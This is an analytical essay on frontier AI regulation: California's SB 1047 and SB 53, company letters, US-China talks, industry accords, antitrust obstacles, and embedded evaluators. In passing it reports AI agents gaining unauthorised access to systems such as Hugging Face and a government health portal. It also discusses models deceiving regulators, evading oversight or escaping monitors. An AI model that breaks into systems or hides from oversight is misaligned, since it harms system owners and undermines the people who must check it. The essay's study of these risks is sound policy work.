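OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener its own letter on 21 August. The company supported the aim of developing and deploying advanced models safely, but wanted the federal government to regulate them. It argued that federal agencies had more expertise in biological and nuclear weapons, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken the United States in its competition with China. It also warned that companies might leave California or decline to release models there.

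Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true. In its letter, OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons, but did not mention the ban on releasing dangerous models, the audits or the requirement to be able to shut a model down.

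OpenAI's argument was reasonable if federal rules were coming. On the same day, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that it doubted Congress would act in time. More than two years later, when OpenAI called for mandatory rules, Congress had still not passed a federal framework.

### Anthropic's case against enforcement before harm

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) objected that the bill, as then drafted, would let California seek large penalties from a company whose safety plan fell short of the state's standards, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement" and thought it premature. It wanted "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement". The company's leaders had spent months drafting its scaling policy, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that a new state agency with no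 experience of building frontier models would probably make worse mistakes, and might force the whole industry to repeat them.

It proposed relying mainly on deterrence. Every large developer would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but the state would not decide what went into the plan. If a plan that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if the catastrophe was a terrorist attack.

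Anthropic compared AI developers with laptop manufacturers. A manufacturer could not realistically prevent a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse. Anthropic therefore thought developers should have a duty to investigate such misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

Deterrence lets companies use what they know about their own models, and it doesn't require the state to predict which safeguards will work. But it has a serious weakness when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would cause $500 billion of damage, and that safeguards costing $300 million would lower its probability from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The safeguards would be worth buying, because they would prevent $500 million of expected damage. But a company that would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion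 would save only $50 million in expected payments, so it would not buy them if it cared only about its own losses.

Anthropic also hoped to win over people who doubted the danger, because they could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". But the public would share that peril, and a later judgment against the developer wouldn't help people killed in an attack.

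The company was willing to accept some early enforcement. It would have let the state act against a developer that published no plan, failed to implement its plan or made false statements about it. It would also have let the state act against imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety. That power could have allowed California to stop an especially dangerous release, but only once the danger was close.

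Supporters replied that SB 1047 was less prescriptive than critics claimed. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argued that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, and that the bill mainly clarified what that duty meant for advanced AI. Companies would still write the details of their own safety plans.

Legislators amended the bill in August, and Wiener said the changes took account of Anthropic's concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The amendments removed the proposed agency, gave some of its powers to another state agency, and limited when California could seek fines. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

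Anthropic was still uneasy that the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the whole bill before any harm had occurred. But this power could have made the ban work as a red line, because a court order can keep a dangerous model off the market, while a fine after a catastrophe may deter only the next company. The power also carried the risk Anthropic described, because a court could block a useful model on weak evidence.

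### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

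He did not adopt the companies' main arguments. He thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His message doesn't discuss the ban on dangerous releases.

The objection about smaller models is fair, but it is at least as good a reason to broaden the bill's coverage as to veto it. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

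The RAISE Act drew similar arguments in 2025. The AI Alliance Association, an industry group, argued that developers could not foresee every harmful use of their products and would probably not offer advanced models in New York, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. One of the bill's supporters in the legislature answered that the state should protect people from harm before it happened. The original RAISE Act and SB 1047 both banned only unreasonable risks, so neither required developers to foresee every harm. But a company would have had to guess what a court would later consider unreasonable.

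### How positions had moved by late 2026

Anthropic was the first of the four companies to move towards regulation. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, praising the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047. Yet in its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It had also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. Companies can be punished under SB 53 for breaking their own rules, but the law does little about weak rules.

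OpenAI changed its position more sharply. On 9 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The company asked Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. It wanted Congress to act before adjourning in December, and promised to support state legislation until then.

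OpenAI also backed four California bills. Newsom signed two of them that day, creating a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. The other two concerned biological threats and chatbot protections for children. According to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four bills but said a recent jump in AI capabilities had made it reconsider.

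Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI's request included "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Such a gate would be a red line only if companies had to pass the tests, not just complete them.

A 2025 federal bill would have banned the deployment of any covered model whose developer was not complying with a government testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The penalty would have been at least $1 million a day. The ban would have depended on whether the developer cooperated, and not directly on how dangerous the model was.

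OpenAI had several reasons to change its mind. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it was preparing to go public. Critics close to the White House accused the AI companies of seeking rules that would protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. OpenAI answered part of that criticism by proposing that the rules apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models and not restrict open models. That would spare small companies the cost, but it would leave a dangerous model unrestricted if someone published its weights.

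The evidence for a change at Google and Meta is weaker. Google signed the EU code and Hassabis has proposed an American standards body, but Meta rejected the code.

### The incentive to promise less

If a state can fine a company for breaking a promise that the company did not have to make, the company has a reason to leave the promise out. Suppose it is choosing between two sentences for its framework:

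- We will not release a model that an outside panel finds dangerous.
- We will consider the views of outside experts before release.

The company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that, in the coming year, it will want to release a model the panel has found dangerous. If the fine were $1 million, the first sentence would cost it an average of $100,000 a year and the second would cost it nothing, a difference a large developer would hardly notice. If the fine were $1 billion, the first sentence would cost an average of $100 million a year, and the company's lawyers would probably insist on the second.

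Larger fines therefore discourage companies from breaking a promise, but also from writing one. Court orders, bad publicity and shareholder lawsuits have the same effects, and may worry a company more than SB 53's fine does.

A few words can decide whether a company has broken its policy, and OpenAI's defence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the phrase "in conjunction with". After reading about that dispute, a lawyer would have good reason to add more conditions to the next policy.

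Anthropic and OpenAI now publish compliance documents separate from their main safety policies, which is roughly what we would expect given this incentive. A company can describe its ambitions in the voluntary policy and put only what it is sure of achieving in the document the state enforces. When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond what the law required.

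A company may also have an innocent reason to write a new document, since SB 53 specifies subjects that a framework must cover and fitting them all into an old document may be harder. The law seems to have broadened what Anthropic covers in at least one area. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber attacks, which SB 53 includes in its definition of catastrophic risk, while version 3.4 of its scaling policy has no cyber threshold.

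Fear of fines under SB 53 is unlikely to have started Anthropic's rewrite, though it may have influenced the final wording. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause the following month. But Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law.

The law can still apply to a voluntary policy kept in a separate document. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. California is also suing OpenAI under a general unfair competition law, alleging that the company's safety promises are deceptive. If that claim succeeds, companies may write both documents more cautiously.

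Legislators can reduce the incentive by making a weak policy costly too. The laws and bills differ a good deal in how they treat a company that writes one:

| Law or bill | Would a vaguer policy protect the company? |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No, because the release ban would still apply and a court could compare the policy with those of similar developers |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Not from the release ban |
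| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | Largely, if the policy still covers the required subjects |
| EU Code of Practice | Only partly, because the company must set criteria for acceptable risk and the Commission can challenge them |
| FRONTIER Act | Only partly, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements |

SB 1047 had an especially useful rule for holding companies to their promises. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether its safety plan was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models. A company that removed a firm promise would look worse than any rival that had kept one. The rule would fail if all the companies weakened their plans together, so a regulator would need to set a minimum.

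## Can rival companies and states agree on shared red lines?

A national law can set minimum standards for the companies it covers, but a developer elsewhere may still release an equally dangerous model. Scientists, governments and companies have therefore tried to agree on limits that would apply to everyone. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about incidents, and American companies had agreed to more outside scrutiny. The strongest joint promise to withhold a dangerous model was still the one companies made in Seoul in May 2024.

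### What a shared red line needs

A company can interpret its own red line as it likes, but rivals that share one need a common definition, some proof that the others are complying, and a penalty for breaking the agreement.

Suppose two companies agree not to release a model that "significantly" raises a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. One counts five percentage points as significant and the other counts 20. If each builds a model that adds ten points, the first must withhold its model, but the second can release its model without breaking the agreement. The companies would need to use the same threshold and the same test, since weak testing would make any model look safer. Some existing policies would be hard to combine in this way, such as DeepSeek's, whose tiers move whenever another company releases a better model.

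The penalty for breaking an agreement has to outweigh the gain, and the less likely the other parties are to discover a breach, the larger the penalty must be. Suppose a company would earn $2 billion by secretly breaking an agreement, and its rivals have a 25 per cent chance of finding out. The penalty would have to exceed $8 billion to make the breach unprofitable on average. If inspectors raised the chance of discovery to 80 per cent, a penalty of just over $2.5 billion would be enough.

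### From Beijing to the Global Call

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement with five red lines. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award. They wrote that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
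- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyber attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The red line on deception protects the other four, because tests are of little use if a model can hide what it can do. The scientists also suggested a penalty for crossing the lines. Each country would register its most advanced models and training runs, and would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met common standards.

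The cyber line is stricter than the companies' policies because it concerns what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. Read literally, it might well have ruled out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical and released with restrictions. But the scientists could not bind any company or government.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 nations and the European Union, but not China, promised to work towards common thresholds for severe risks. They said a model might cross such a threshold if it could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight.

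The ministers wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The declaration from that summit set no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Governments faced no penalty for abandoning the process their ministers had promised, so a change of government or political mood was enough to end their progress.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. By July 2026, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that had made the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were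 not on the list of organisations.

The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". They give examples but endorse none, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign but postponed the hardest part of the work. One example would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could attack critical infrastructure. OpenAI could argue that GPT-6 Cyber complies because the company gives the model only to vetted customers. A treaty with that wording might change little unless it also specified how much control is enough.

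The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. They point out that the United States and China have already agreed not to let AI control nuclear launches, and that all 193 members of UNESCO have adopted a prohibition on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. These precedents are encouraging but weak, because neither country wanted to hand over control of its nuclear weapons anyway, and UNESCO's text is an unenforceable recommendation. A limit on advanced models would require each government to give up something it wants.

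Two days after the call's launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The call asked for the kind of agreement he was rejecting, though he was not replying to it directly. Any effective agreement would need to include the United States and China, and by mid-November 2026 they had announced nothing close to one. At the start of December, the call's deadline looked almost certain to be missed.

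### The talks between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did agree to something more modest at their summit in Washington in September 2026. Their governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue".

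China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A few days later, Trump ordered his officials to propose a federal definition of super intelligence within 60 days. The difference in names may not matter much, but the two governments would have to agree on much harder definitions to share a red line.

An incident channel between the US and China could help the two governments develop some of what a red line needs, although it would normally be used after something has gone wrong, whereas a red line is meant to prevent it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. He thought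 a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Had the portal been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the breach for a deliberate American attack, and a quick explanation could have prevented a crisis. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. With a threshold that high, they might never tell each other about near misses, which would give them earlier warning that a model was dangerous.

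On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Common tests would be a real step towards a common definition. But the governments could use the same tests and still disagree about which results should stop a release, and Bessent did not say that either government would have to stop one.

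The next round of talks was due in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Several experts told VOA they expected little more than an exchange of views about risk. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each government therefore has reason to suspect that the other wants a limit to gain an advantage.

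### What companies have proposed

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow down automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They signed as employees, so the statement did not commit their companies to anything.

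Dario Amodei set out a plan for this in his September essay. He first wanted outside evaluators placed in each company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". After that, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

A limit on pace alone would let a company eventually build a model with any capability, as long as it got there slowly, while a red line alone would let it move as fast as it liked until it reached the line. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about aligning dangerous models from the weak ones available then, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

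He proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so. This was the part of his plan closest to a refusal to deploy, and it would be a red line if companies had to wait for that confirmation before releasing a model. But in September Anthropic committed only to giving the evaluators access.

In his November essay, Amodei listed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let in outside evaluators. The law would also slow progress at the frontier and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A legal limit on how much of its own development an AI system could take over would come closer to a shared red line than anything in the September plan. Amodei offered the list as an early outline for lawmakers, and Anthropic's rivals have no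 duty to follow it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, has the broadest support among American companies. Each company made four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quoted:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
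2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

If the auditor finds that a company's monitors miss half of its model's attempts to break into other systems, the company has promised to fix the problem, but not to withdraw the model in the meantime. The Accord sets no level of capability at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a test method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits by very different standards. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so this could improve.

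The Accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That summary is a little harsh, because the companies did promise to let outsiders check their work. Meta's signature was a small advance, since it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The signatories also acknowledged that turning the commitments into law might make sense.

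The Dumfries House Principles are vaguer. King Charles brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, helped them produce ten principles, which they published on 4 December. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took part. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), one principle is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. A company could call almost any decision prudent, and the participants did not intend to prescribe a regulatory system.

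In IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that to put the principles into practice, companies would have to establish who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, keep testing it as it changes, and be able to intervene when something goes wrong.

The table compares these statements with the promise companies made at Seoul.

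| Statement | Who made it | Does it contain a refusal to deploy? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Yes, if a company judges that it cannot reduce the risk enough |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Senior employees of several developers | None reported |
| Amodei's September 2026 plan | Anthropic, with support from rivals' leaders | No, though it asks companies to take time to make models safe |
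| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies and Trump | No, though companies must fix the problems they find |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Technology companies and other participants | None reported |

The 2026 proposals improve on Seoul in one respect, because Amodei's plan and the Accord provide for outsiders to check what companies are doing. At Seoul, companies promised to withhold dangerous models but did not agree on who would verify that they did. A shared red line would need both the promise and the outside checks, but companies have so far agreed to them in separate documents.

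### Why an agreement to delay may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Suppose two companies could each release a better model in March. Neither wants to wait, because its customers would switch to the other. If they agree to hold both models until September, customers pay for weaker models for six months and cannot get a better one by switching.

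Courts and officials have reason to distrust agreements between rival companies. In 1969, the American government sued the country's largest carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

A safety motive may not be enough of a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

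Rival companies would probably have a better antitrust defence if they agreed on a specific red line than if they agreed to improve all their models more slowly. The law often allows competitors to set safety standards together, and a rule against releasing models that fail a published test looks more like a safety standard. But a standard that kept a product off the market could still lead to a lawsuit, particularly if the companies that wrote it benefited from it.

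Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, on 18 September 2026. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that the July statement shows the coordination started earlier. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that antitrust laws "do not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

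To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and the public statements are fairly weak evidence of one. Altman, for instance, promised to admit evaluators but did not promise to delay a product. The suit may matter more as a warning, because if companies can face a class action for agreeing with an essay, their lawyers will be very cautious about a written agreement to withhold models.

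Amodei had anticipated the problem. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated between the companies or "at least" enabled them to talk. The government would not have to take part in the talks, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver might let companies compare test results and safeguards, but it would not necessarily cover an agreement to hold back a model, which is what a shared red line requires. If the waiver were only a promise by officials not to prosecute, customers could still sue, and protection against those lawsuits would have to be based in legislation.

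According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if companies control its safety through private agreements. Rowley and Amodei both consider AI dangerous and see a role for government, but they disagree about how much companies may settle among themselves.

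Companies can also influence each other without an agreement. Amodei wrote that when new recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is probably the safest method legally, because each company makes its own decision.

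thezvi liked the method but worried that candidates might praise whatever they thought Anthropic wanted to hear. He also considered Anthropic's own standards far too low to be a good model for the industry. Imitation has a further limitation as a way of creating red lines. It works well for practices that help a company to recruit, but withholding a profitable model could cost the company more than any recruit is worth, and a rival that copied the practice could drop it at any time.

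### What evaluators inside a company can see

Rivals will be reluctant to stop unless they can tell whether the others have stopped too. Embedding outside evaluators in companies is the most developed proposal for checking this. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models.

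Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. The terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* mentions an earlier report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

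The table roughly shows how the team could help check a shared red line. Its answers are inferences from the published terms.

| Question | Could METR's team find out? |
|---|---|
| Did the company run the tests it claims to have run? | Probably, from internal records and conversations with staff |
| Did it stop a training run? | Probably, if the run was on systems the team can see |
| Has it quietly weakened a safeguard? | Often, though a small change would be easy to miss |
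| Are customers getting around the safeguards? | Only indirectly, because customer data are off limits |
| Does a new design explain a sudden gain in ability? | Perhaps not, because the architecture is off limits |
| Did its lawyers warn that a release would break the agreement? | No, if the advice is privileged |
| Is a rival keeping to the agreement? | No, unless the rival admits evaluators too |

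According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work with its competitors, though it says it generally tries to share the details when there is a strong enough reason. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but under a shared red line the evaluators would have to tell rivals at least whether the company had complied. Lawyers would have to approve even that, because coordinating a delay among competitors through a go-between could also create an antitrust problem.

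Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell pointed out that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades.

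How much this matters depends on the kind of breach. Suppose the evaluators can read a random tenth of a company's documents. If only one document reveals a breach, they have a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If 30 documents do, their chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. They are therefore much more likely to notice a large forbidden training run, which involves many people and a lot of computing power, than an exemption from a safety filter that one manager grants to one customer. Real evaluators should do better than these figures, because they would look first where they expected trouble.

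Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and so far only METR has this much access. Companies' red lines agree most closely on biological weapons, but SecureBio, which has more specialised knowledge of them than METR, is in Anthropic's lowest tier and has the least independence. It carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them, though Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more freedom. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about what evaluators could not see.

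Verification between countries would be harder still. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would be likely to trust an evaluator chosen by the other country's companies. Each could look for signs from outside, such as very large data centres visible in satellite images, but the images can't show whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.
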